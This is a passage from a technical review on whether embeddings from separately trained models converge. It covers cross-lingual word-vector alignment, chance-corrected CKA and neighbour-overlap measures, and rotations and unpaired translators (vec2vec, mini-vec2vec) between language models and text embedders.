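Finnish lagged far behind with separate training, but joint training nearly eliminated the difference. Finnish and English can therefore share a geometry that works well for translation. Convergence would require separately trained models to reach such a geometry without help, whereas the joint program learns from matched words in translated sentences.

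Finnish also had much less text. Its parallel corpus contained 55 million English words, compared with 308 to 503 million for the other languages. Ormazabal and colleagues accept that the smaller corpus and differences in structure both probably contributed to the mismatch.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Offline Mapping*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2020) removed the need for translated text. They trained English vectors and kept them fixed. They then trained the other language's vectors from scratch, replacing the context vectors of words in a small dictionary with those of their English translations. The dictionary could be as simple as a list of identically spelled words, and the program improved it during training.

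On Wikipedia text this averaged 67.5 per cent over six languages in both directions, compared with 65.1 for VecMap. From English to Finnish the score rose from 45.1 to 51.5. These gains are much smaller than the 39 points Finnish gained from joint training, although the corpora and test words differ. Much of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from the translated sentences.

*IsoVec* instead adds the desired similarity of shape to the training objective. Training minimises

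(1 − β) L(skip-gram) + β L(shape),

where L(shape) measures the mismatch with a fixed English space and β sets how much it counts. One version needs no translations. It takes the 2,000 most frequent words of each language, sorts the cosines between all pairs of them, and rewards a high correlation between the two sorted lists.

The researchers trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors on news and aligned them with English vectors trained on web pages. With ordinary training, unpaired VecMap found no correct translations. With the added term, P@1 rose to 13.5 per cent for Bengali, 13.1 for Ukrainian and 6.8 for Tamil. These scores are low, but they equal or exceed those from ordinary training when the English text was also news. The news corpus was the same under both kinds of training, so it did not by itself make alignment impossible. The study did not test whether the altered vectors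 represent the three languages as well as ordinary ones do.

The cause of the zeros is less clear, because the English web corpus was also about 26 times the size of the original English news corpus, and the English vectors came from a different implementation of skip-gram. A very large English news corpus also gave zeros for Ukrainian and Tamil, without any change of domain. With known pairs, moving from that large news corpus to the web corpus lowered the scores by 2.6 to 5.5 points. This is better evidence that domain has an effect, although the web corpus was also smaller.

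The experiments also cast some doubt on the evidence from language distance. Among runs on the same language pair, a smaller Gromov–Hausdorff distance should go with higher accuracy. This held only for Ukrainian, where the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the correlation was positive for Bengali and Tamil. The measure may detect large differences between language pairs but not small ones.

### Words that only partly correspond

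Some mismatch should remain even with perfect training, because translations do not always mean the same thing. Vulić and colleagues consider outright mismatches like the Spanish *dedo* (finger or toe) relatively rare. Partial mismatches are probably more common. The Hungarian *hét*, for example, means both "seven" and "week", so its neighbours combine those of both English words.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured how closely 1,010 everyday meanings align across 41 languages. They took each word's 100 nearest neighbours, translated them, and correlated the word's similarities to these neighbours with the corresponding similarities in the other language. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations. This method requires no map between the two languages'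 embedding spaces. For example, the neighbours of *beautiful* include *colourful* (0.55), *love* (0.53) and *delicate* (0.51), but the French *beau* is much less similar to their translations (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20).

Words for numbers, time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. *Dog* scored 0.37, *water* 0.28, and *feather* and *branch* 0.12. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to tightly organised systems. In a language that counts in tens, the relation between five and ten is nearly fixed, whereas how people write about feathers is much less constrained.

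Even when the researchers compared English with English, using vectors from two different corpora, the average score was only 0.53. Differences between corpora could therefore explain much of the gap between the score of 0.37 for *dog* and a perfect score of 1.

Cultural differences predicted some of the variation. Thompson and colleagues compared societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, and languages of more similar societies had better-aligned vocabularies, even after controlling for shared linguistic history and geographic distance. Random noise in the vectors would not produce this relationship. But people from similar cultures may also write similar Wikipedia articles. The main findings held when the researchers used film subtitles or added text from the wider web, which makes this explanation less likely.

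Large studies of word meaning usually rely on text statistics, which creates what Vulić and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. If embeddings are the evidence that meanings differ, those differences can't independently explain why the embeddings differ. Thompson and colleagues partly address this by checking their scores against human ratings of 201 Dutch–English translation pairs. The correlation was 0.33, so the scores reflect some real differences in meaning but also much else.

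*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating language from subject matter. The study used 38,500 essays that native speakers of 35 languages wrote in English for a language test, all in response to the same 28 prompts. In a single model of all the essays, those by people who shared a native language were more alike than those by people who didn't. The effect was smaller for high-scoring essays but did not disappear. Because everyone wrote in English on the same set of topics, vocabulary and subject don't easily explain the effect. However, culture and schooling still varied along with native language.

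The researchers also trained separate word vectors for each group of writers and compared the distances between words. Distances within clusters of related words, such as foods or body parts, were more similar across groups than distances between clusters. Wikipedia articles in the 35 languages showed the same pattern. This could make a single rotation fit poorly, because it has to align all the clusters at once without changing the distances between them. But each group wrote only about 1,100 short essays, far less text than was needed to align English with itself, so some of the differences are probably noise.

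Lewis and colleagues do not determine the cause. Speakers may associate family with food because they eat with their families, or a language may link two ideas because one word happens to cover both. Only the second is a difference in the language itself, although each can reinforce the other.

### What the comparisons establish

The effects of corpus size and subject matter are well established, because researchers produced mismatches without changing the languages. Too little text degrades the alignment of English with English, and a change of domain makes unpaired alignment of English with Spanish fail. No experiment isolates the effect of language equally well. The gaps that remain for Basque and Tamil are the best evidence of such an effect, but differences in the quality of the vectors or lemmatisers could explain part of them.

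The effects of language and corpus size may also be impossible to separate completely, because a corpus that is large enough for one language can be too small for another. The adversarial method worked for English and Hungarian with full Wikipedias but did badly with 1.1 million sentences per language, which was still enough for Spanish. This is probably because Hungarian has many more word forms, so each form appears less often in the same amount of text and its vector is less reliable.

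## How the verdict depends on the measure of similarity

Most of the evidence for convergence in general comes from similarity scores between language models and image models, and the same models can converge by one score but not by another. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 image models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. After a correction for chance, neighbour overlap between these models kept rising, while CKA mostly stopped rising.

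### Why bigger models score higher by chance

CKA compares two models' tables of similarities among the same inputs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a table built from them has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small entries elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

Shi and colleagues give a formula for this chance level. If one shuffles one model's inputs so that the rows no longer correspond, the average CKA is

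√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the two models' effective numbers of dimensions, which are higher when the variance spreads over more directions. For random embeddings of d numbers with equal variance in every direction, this comes to about d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.2 with 256 numbers per input, 0.5 with 1,024 and 0.8 with 4,096. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but width still matters. In two families of image models whose members differ in width, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a pair's total width and its chance threshold.

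Neighbour overlap barely has this problem. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is k / (n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever their width.

Depth also inflates scores. A network produces a different embedding of each input at every layer, and researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond. They therefore often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons. The more comparisons they make, the higher the best score tends to be by chance alone.

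Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random vectors explain the scores of wide models, because real embeddings are highly structured. They describe each embedding as a sum of directions that represent the input's attributes, such as "animal" or "striped". In a wider space, these directions can be closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less, and the similarity of two inputs depends more on the attributes they share. On this account, some of the extra agreement between wide models is real. The two explanations are compatible. Shuffling preserves each model's structure, and the scores are still raised afterward, so chance accounts for part of the effect, and shared attributes could account for some of the rest.

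### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level separately for every pair of models. They keep one model's embeddings in place and shuffle the other's, so that a picture of a horse may end up with a caption about a bridge, and compute the score again. This preserves each model's width and internal geometry and destroys only the correspondence. A few hundred shuffles produce a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the models were unrelated. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of these scores together with the real one. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a real score s becomes

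max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect agreement stays at 1. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researchers apply each shuffle to every layer of one model and take the highest score again, so that the threshold accounts for the search over layer pairs.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Models | Measure | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
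|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair | CKA | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Large pair | CKA | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Small pair | Neighbour overlap | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Large pair | Neighbour overlap | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

Raw CKA is much higher for the large models than for the small ones, but the whole increase comes from the higher threshold. The threshold for neighbour overlap is low and does not change with model size, so calibration hardly affects the increase in overlap.

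The real results follow a similar pattern. The next table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the image models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

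Unbiased CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, so it is the measure closest to dictionary induction. However, the researchers computed it for only 48 of the 204 pairs of models.

For all 204 pairs, the real pairing scored significantly above chance on CKA as well as on neighbour overlap, so some global agreement remained. But its tendency to grow with ability, which is the main evidence that models are converging, largely disappeared.

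To test agreement on short distances, Gröger and colleagues used a form of CKA that replaces each inner product with exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ set to 0.1, two inputs 0.5 apart contribute about four millionths as much as an input compared with itself, so only very close pairs count. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0, and most pairs of models did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that models share neighbours but not distances, because such a small σ makes nearly every off-diagonal entry close to zero and leaves little agreement to detect. With σ set to 0.5, agreement was significant again.

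### The problem with calibrating a maximum

Shi and colleagues object that the highest real score and the threshold may come from different layers. Suppose that in a small model, one pair of layers, A, has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair, B, has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.35. The highest score, 0.50, comes from A, but the threshold, about 0.35, comes from B, so the calibrated maximum is 0.23. In a larger model, A's CKA rises to 0.60 with the same chance level, while B's CKA rises to 0.58 and its chance level to 0.55. The calibrated maximum falls to 0.11, even though calibrating A alone would have shown an increase from 0.47 to 0.58.

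They tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each image model, averaged over the image models.

| Family | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families.

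This weakens the evidence against global convergence without providing strong evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a trend to reach statistical significance. The results for unbiased CKA also differ between the two studies. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should barely affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found that the trend disappeared. This may be because Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families.

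Preprocessing can change the result too, even for neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues limit extreme coordinates before comparing models. With this step, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ models, but without it the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting a model's average embedding from every input raised neighbour overlap for all the pairs of models they compared.

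The verdict also depends on the choice of inputs. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on single English words, in groups of 500 from the most to the least common. Overlap fell as the words became rarer, and the drop was roughly proportional to one divided by the square root of word frequency. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate as the number of examples grows, which suggests that models disagree about rare words partly because they have seen too few examples of them.

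### Agreement on links but not on lengths

You and colleagues used the overlap between two models' minimum spanning trees as their global measure that ignores distances. They found that this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models after calibration and generally grew with model size.

Tree overlap may be a less global measure than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links two models' trees shared. This would explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap have a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance for nearly all pairs of models, but it remains unclear whether they become more common as models grow.

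The results on distances are more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ here sets how much mismatch they tolerate. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one model counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. The table gives the percentage of the original score that remained.

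| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A stricter requirement has to lower the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence. It is more telling that, at both scales, the score also grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. The figures are close to what we would expect if shared links typically differed in length by a little under 20 per cent, which is partial agreement but far from exact.

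Bangachev and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why neighbours match better than distances. In their account, two inputs are neighbours if they share many attributes, but models weight those attributes differently. Any good model will place a horse near a zebra. A model that gives more weight to coat patterns will place them further apart, but still closer to each other than to a violin.

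Two models could also rank all distances in the same order and differ only because one stretches long distances more than short ones. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve that could rescale the distances in any way that preserved their order. For the typical pair of models, the curve explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained. The models therefore differ in more than how they scale distances.

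### Similarity without learning

Shuffling can show that two models respond to the same inputs in similar ways, but not that the similarity came from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 language models with untrained, randomly initialised versions of the same models. On 800 reasoning problems, the untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 versus 0.435).

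Chance cannot explain the neighbour result, because with 5 neighbours among 800 problems the expected overlap is only 0.006. But a random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two problems with similar wording may be close together in many untrained models. The permutation test would not remove the resulting overlap, because that overlap depends on the correct pairing of inputs.

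The two averages do not show how much of the trained models' similarity was already there before training. Training may replace superficial similarities with learned ones, which would lower the total even as the models came to share more knowledge. Separating the two kinds of similarity would require inputs that look different but mean the same thing, such as translations.

Word embeddings are less open to this objection. Skip-gram starts with an independent random vector for each word, so *dog* is no closer to *cat* than to *car* before training, and two untrained spaces are similar only by chance. The similarity between English and Spanish word vectors must therefore come from training on the two corpora.

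### What dictionary induction needs

The table, adapted from an ordering by Shi and colleagues, lists forms of agreement from weakest to strongest. Each row implies the rows above it.

| What the models agree on | Measure that reaches its maximum | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap at that k | The order of those neighbours and all distances |
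| Each input's ranking of all the others | Neighbour overlap at every k | How distances from different inputs compare |
| The order of all distances | Rank correlation of distances | The sizes of the distances |
| Distances, up to rescaling and an added constant | Ordinary correlation of distances | The scale and the constant |
| Distances, up to rescaling | CKA | The scale |
| All distances | Fit of an orthogonal map, after centring | Only orientation and position |

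Agreement on the spanning tree is also weaker than agreement on the order of all distances, but it neither implies nor follows from agreement on neighbours. These comparisons assume perfect agreement. When agreement is partial, two models can have a high CKA because their broad categories match and still share few close neighbours.

An orthogonal map fits two languages perfectly only if all their distances match (the last row). Dictionary induction can succeed without an exact match, because each mapped word only has to land closer to its translation than to any other candidate. This is guaranteed if the word lands within half the distance from its translation to that translation's nearest competitor. The distances must therefore match approximately across the whole space, and more closely where words are close together.

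Neither shared neighbours nor agreement on the order of all distances guarantees this, since both hold in the earlier example of four items on a line. However, Shi and colleagues note mathematical results showing that neighbour links can determine the whole geometry up to scale if the points are dense in a space of few dimensions and k grows suitably with their number. Learned embeddings usually vary in too many directions for these results to apply.

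*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence. It aligned image and text embeddings with a single orthogonal map and no known pairs, using a method descended from work on word translation. CKA strongly predicted how well this worked. According to Shi and colleagues, unbiased CKA was a better predictor than neighbour overlap at k = 10. The matches were coarse, and on average about 15 per cent of the candidates ranked ahead of the true partner. That would be far too imprecise for a dictionary, because thousands of other words would rank ahead of the correct translation.

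The unpaired method could also fail when the geometries were similar. When one speech encoder processed two speakers reading the same sentences, using the original coordinates matched every sentence correctly, but the unpaired method ranked the true partner behind about 26 per cent of the candidates.

Measures that depend on distances across the whole space, such as calibrated CKA and Procrustes distance, therefore provide the most relevant evidence for dictionary induction. Work on languages supports this, since Dubossarsky and colleagues predicted translation accuracy better from the spread of variance than from networks of nearest neighbours. When similarity is measured across the whole space, its growth with model ability is weak or disputed. Rising neighbour overlap gives little reason to expect that a rotation will translate between Thai and English. If such a rotation failed, that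 would not show that the two languages' neighbourhoods differ.

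## Language models trained separately on different text

A word vector gives a word the same position in every sentence. Language models compute a new vector for each word from its context and can also embed whole sentences, so they may share structure that word vectors lack. Zhou and colleagues used known translations to test how well models of different languages line up. Jha and colleagues tested whether English models line up without matching pairs. Neither study tested alignment across languages without matching pairs, which is where word vectors often failed.

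### Nine models of nine languages

Zhou and colleagues used the Goldfish models, small language models each trained on text in a single language. They compared the models for English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, which makes 36 pairs. All nine models have the same design, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. They have separate vocabularies and share no parameters.

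To embed a sentence, the researchers averaged the model's vectors for its tokens (words and word fragments), giving later tokens more weight because their vectors draw on more of the sentence. This method produced the average CKA of 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For individual words that correspond within the translated sentences, the average was only 0.38, compared with 0.03 when shuffled. Some of the agreement between sentences may therefore come from properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic or length.

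Models trained on related languages had more similar representations. CKA was 0.82 for English and German and 0.81 for English and French (0.86 in one of the paper's tables), but 0.65 for Chinese and Hindi and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The next table gives the rank correlation of CKA with several properties of the language pairs.

| Property of the pair | Correlation with CKA |
|---|---|
| Difference in syntax | −0.64 |
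| Geographic distance | −0.44 |
| Average prediction error of the two models | −0.43 |
| Distance in the family tree | −0.37 |
| Difference in speech sounds | −0.12 (not significant) |

Syntax remained a significant predictor after Zhou and colleagues accounted for prediction error. But the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so one unusual model affects eight of the values. The distances are also correlated with one another, and the researchers do not try to separate their effects.

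Agreement also grew as the training text increased from 5 megabytes to 10, 100 and 1,000. The model was also made larger between 10 and 100 megabytes, but only the text changed between 100 and 1,000. Wider embeddings, which can raise CKA by chance, therefore cannot explain the final increase.

English also agreed well with four languages with less available text: Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic. Their scores for translated sentences exceeded those for shuffled ones by 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for English and French.

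Stray English text in the other corpora could produce such agreement. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each corpus and found that at most 0.1 per cent of the lines in the eight main non-English corpora were English. That is about 1 megabyte per corpus, which is probably too little to explain the results, although checking whole lines can miss English phrases within lines of another language.

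The Goldfish models might also have similar representations because they share a design. The researchers therefore compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups. CKA averaged 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

| | English | Chinese | Portuguese | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.70 | | | |
| Portuguese | 0.84 | 0.69 | | |
| Polish | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | |
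| Italian | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Distance between languages explains only part of this pattern. Polish is related to English and Italian, yet the Polish model agrees with the English and Italian models no better than the Chinese model does, even after subtracting the shuffled scores. This may be because the Polish model has a different architecture and shorter embeddings than the others. The check for stray English covered only the Goldfish corpora, so it does not rule out English text in the training data of these models.

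### A rotation for whole sentences

Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others, where it found 88.7 per cent of translations. When they added sentences from the first 4,000 pairs to the search as possible wrong answers, the score fell to 77.5 per cent.

More flexible maps did worse than the rotation at finding translations. A linear map that could stretch and skew the space found 81.4 per cent, and a small neural network found 80.9 per cent, although both placed test sentences closer to their translations on average than the rotation did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the search depends on angles, which a rotation preserves and the flexible maps distort.

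These scores come from the models' last layer. The middle layers did better, even with the larger set of candidates. A rotation from English found 98.1 per cent of French sentences, 97.7 per cent of Chinese ones and 92.2 per cent of Arabic ones. The best maps between English and Chinese word vectors were right only about 40 per cent of the time, but matching words is harder. A sentence contains many words that help to identify it, and the sentence search had about 5,000 candidates, compared with up to 200,000 in word translation.

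The match is also far from exact. In the eighth layer, the gap between the rotated English embeddings and those of their translations was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the translations' embeddings. If the vectors in both languages have similar lengths, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.57 to 0.69. The search succeeds because other sentences are usually further away.

About nine tenths of the gap lies outside the ten directions in which the target model's embeddings vary most. Those embeddings vary mainly along 43 to 67 directions out of 768, whereas the gap is spread over 147 to 246. The two spaces therefore match fairly well in their main directions and poorly in many minor ones. A similar pattern may explain why some language pairs that had failed succeeded after their word vectors were reduced to 40 dimensions.

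### Moving a fact between models

Two models can arrange sentences similarly even if neither can use the other's vectors. Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model can use another's vectors by moving facts between models. For example, the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist". The researchers rotate the English model's vectors for *France* and substitute them for the German model's vectors for *Japan*, from a chosen layer up to the last. They count the transfer as a success if the German model then gives *Paris* a higher probability than before.

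The 30 countries gave 870 such combinations for each language. The rotated English vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of them across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Vectors from the target model itself, which set a ceiling, succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. Random vectors with the same mean and spread succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors did worse than the random ones.

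The researchers also tested other kinds of facts between English and German. The table gives the percentage of successes for the four largest sets.

| Fact | Vectors from the German model | Rotated English vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Landmark to city | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Country to continent | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |

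The researchers had fitted the rotations to embeddings of whole sentences and did not refit them for this task, so the results are good evidence that the rotations carry information the other model can use. Chance agreement between two tables of similarities would not produce these results.

The success rates still call for some caution. For the five-language comparison, the researchers chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. German scored 85 per cent with its best layer, but 79.7 per cent with a fixed one. A success also means only that *Paris* became more likely, and the model's first choice may still have been another city. The measure can also mislead when the new capital becomes more likely but the original one gains even more. This often happened with the flexible linear map, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their main results.

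All these rotations depend on known translations, and the study did not try any unpaired method. Six of the nine main languages are Indo-European, and the four languages with less text were tested only with CKA. The study also leaves out Finnish, Estonian, Korean, Thai and Basque, where many of the failures with word vectors occurred. The results are good evidence that language models trained separately on different languages can share a geometry, but they do not establish that the map between models could be found without translations.

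### Distance within a single multilingual model

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that distant languages agree less even when one model learns all the languages together. This suggests that separate training is not the only cause. The study tested three grammatical constructions in 15 languages, using four multilingual models.

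One construction was the agreement between a subject and its verb. A model should predict *is* after "The man near the cabinet" and *are* after "The men near the cabinet." The researchers looked for a single direction in the model's internal vectors that controls this choice. They tested a direction by replacing the part of the vector along it with that part from the other sentence and checking whether the predicted verb changed. They then used the direction found in one language to make the same kind of change in another.

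The directions transferred between languages much better than in control tests, even when the languages had different scripts. But they transferred less well as the languages' syntax became less similar, at all nine sentence positions that Boguraev and colleagues analysed across the three constructions. The amount of training text in a language had no consistent relation to transfer, although that analysis covered at most 13 languages in one model.

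Joint training therefore does not remove the effect of distance. But in a multilingual model, related languages also share more word fragments and more words of common origin, and Boguraev and colleagues could not separate the effects of this overlap from those of grammar. The Goldfish models have separate vocabularies, so shared fragments cannot directly explain why models of more distant languages agree less. Differences in grammar could explain both results, but so could the differences in subject matter or culture that tend to accompany them.

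### Translating between English models without pairs

Vec2vec, the program by Jha and colleagues, translates between text embedders, which are models that turn a passage into a single vector. It consists of small neural networks: an input adapter and an output adapter for each embedder, and a network that both embedders share. To translate a vector x from embedder A to embedder B, the program passes it through A's input adapter, the shared network and B's output adapter. The result is F(x), and G is the translation in the other direction. Using A's output adapter instead of B's gives R(x), a reconstruction of x in A's space.

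For vectors from A, training minimises a sum of the form

adversarial terms + λ₁‖R(x) − x‖² + λ₂‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + λ₃ × shape term,

where the λs set how much each part counts. The vectors from B contribute corresponding terms. The adversarial terms use discriminators, as in word translation, both on the translated vectors and on the two embedders' vectors inside the shared network. The λ₁ term penalises reconstructions that differ from the original vector.

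The λ₂ term, or round-trip term, penalises vectors that don't return to their starting point when translated into the other space and back. This term alone can't ensure the right translation, because a program that turned animals into vehicles and back would also satisfy it. The shape term penalises differences between the inner products of translated vectors and those in the target space. When Jha and colleagues removed the round-trip term, the shape term or the discriminators inside the shared network, accuracy between two unrelated embedders fell from 91 per cent to zero.

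The experiments used five embedders (GTR, E5, GTE, Stella and Granite) and passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For training, the two embedders in each pair received a million passages each, with none in common. In tests, the program picked the right vector from 8,192 candidates for 82 to 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the pair and direction.

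Six of the 20 directions are weak evidence because they translate between E5, GTE and Stella, which all derive from BERT, an earlier language model. The raw vectors of these three models already matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation. The other 14 directions are stronger evidence, because raw vectors matched almost none of the passages and vec2vec still matched 82 to 100 per cent. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the earlier test with 15 runs showed that most runs between unrelated embedders can fail.

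The program also needs a lot of text. With a million GTR vectors but only 10,000 GTE vectors, it translated from GTE to GTR correctly 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 81 per cent with 50,000 GTE vectors.

### Tweets, medical records and CLIP

Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators to tweets and medical records, without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for a few directions, with each match chosen from 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for the others.

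| Direction | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both from BERT) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stella to GTR | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| Granite to GTR | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Granite to GTE | 95 | 95 | 8 |
| GTR to E5 | 84 | 53 | 1 |

The translators kept most of their accuracy on tweets but lost much of it on medical records. The maps may not have become much worse. From GTR to E5, the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one was 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on medical records, but accuracy was 84 per cent on Natural Questions and 1 per cent on medical records. Medical records probably resemble one another so closely that an error of the same size is enough to match a vector to the wrong record.

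These tests also differ from the domain experiments with English and Spanish word vectors, in which the two sides covered different subjects while the map was being learned. Vec2vec learns its map from the same kind of text on both sides, and only the test passages come from elsewhere. The results show that a learned map can still work on new subjects, but not that vec2vec could learn one from Wikipedia passages on one side and medical records on the other.

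Vec2vec performed much worse with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It found 35 per cent of the matches when translating from Granite to CLIP's text embeddings and 72 per cent in the opposite direction. Between CLIP and either GTE or E5, it found at most 1 per cent in either direction. CLIP's training data and objective both differ from those of the other embedders, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also did not include a map fitted to paired embeddings for comparison, so the failures could come from vec2vec's search.

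### A simpler map between the same models

Vec2vec's success is limited evidence that the spaces have similar shapes, because its neural networks could bend one space to fit the other. Dar's mini-vec2vec is more informative because its map is linear and close to a rotation. It found 96 to 100 per cent of the matches in all 20 directions. It found 96 per cent from E5 to GTR, compared with 82 per cent for vec2vec.

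A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar ran each direction three times and found almost no variation. The only exception was the pair GTE and GTR, for which the program sometimes produced a worse map. Increasing the number of clusters from 20 to 30 made this rarer, and even the worse maps found about 90 per cent of the matches.

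These embedders' spaces are similar enough for a nearly rigid map to align them, and the search can find that map reliably. But Dar assumes that the texts on both sides come from the same distribution, and takes them all from Natural Questions. The program matches clusters across the two spaces, which could fail if the texts covered different topics and so formed different clusters.

### What the English embedders already share

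The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns models trained on different data. How well these experiments test it depends on how much training text the embedders share, which Jha and colleagues do not report. The three embedders derived from BERT share at least the text that BERT was trained on. GTR is built on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa, so their overlap is harder to judge. All five can represent general English text, so some overlap is likely. It would make the embedding spaces more similar even if models trained on different kinds of data did not converge.

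Another objection is that sentence embeddings carry information that has little to do with meaning. They may reflect how often certain tokens occur, how long a passage is, or whether it is a question. Two sets of passages from the same English collection will have nearly the same mix of these properties. An alignment method could use these properties, as it could use topic clusters, to match the two models' embeddings even if the models represented meaning quite differently.

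Some of the results show that translated vectors contain a good deal of meaning, which counts against the strongest form of this objection. Jha and colleagues used translated vectors to guess the topics of tweets, and did about as well as with the target embedder's own vectors. They also reconstructed text from translated vectors of company emails. For some pairs of embedders, another language model classified up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original email.

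This does not establish that meaning guided the alignment. If the program found the right rotation from cues such as token frequency, that rotation would align all the other information too. A better test would remove the shared cues by using two languages with different vocabularies and scripts. Highly metaphorical sentences would be an even harder test, because their translations may have similar meanings but few corresponding words.

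### Unpaired alignment across languages

Neither Jha and colleagues nor Dar tried to align models of different languages. Granite can process several languages, but they tested it only on English, so their results don't show whether unpaired alignment of sentence embeddings would work between languages.

Work on images and text suggests a way to make such a search more reliable. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) aligns image models with text models using images and captions that do not match. Its method, ConsensusAlign, requires several models of each kind. All the image models process the same images, so their vectors can be matched image by image, and the text models' vectors can be matched in the same way. The method combines the vectors within each kind, searches for a single rotation between the two combined spaces, and uses that rotation to derive a map for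 every pair of an image model and a text model.

The researchers tested each of 21 pairs of models five times, and counted a test as a failure if, on average, more than 5 per cent of the texts ranked above an image's true caption. Searching separately for each pair failed in 68 of the 105 tests, while the combined search never failed. Both methods used the same models, so most of the failures came from the search, as with English and Chinese word vectors.

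One could combine several models of each language in the same way. The method's success with images and captions makes this worth trying, but is only indirect evidence that it would work for languages. The images and captions also came from two halves of one collection, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work if the two datasets covered different subjects.

### What two corpora must have in common

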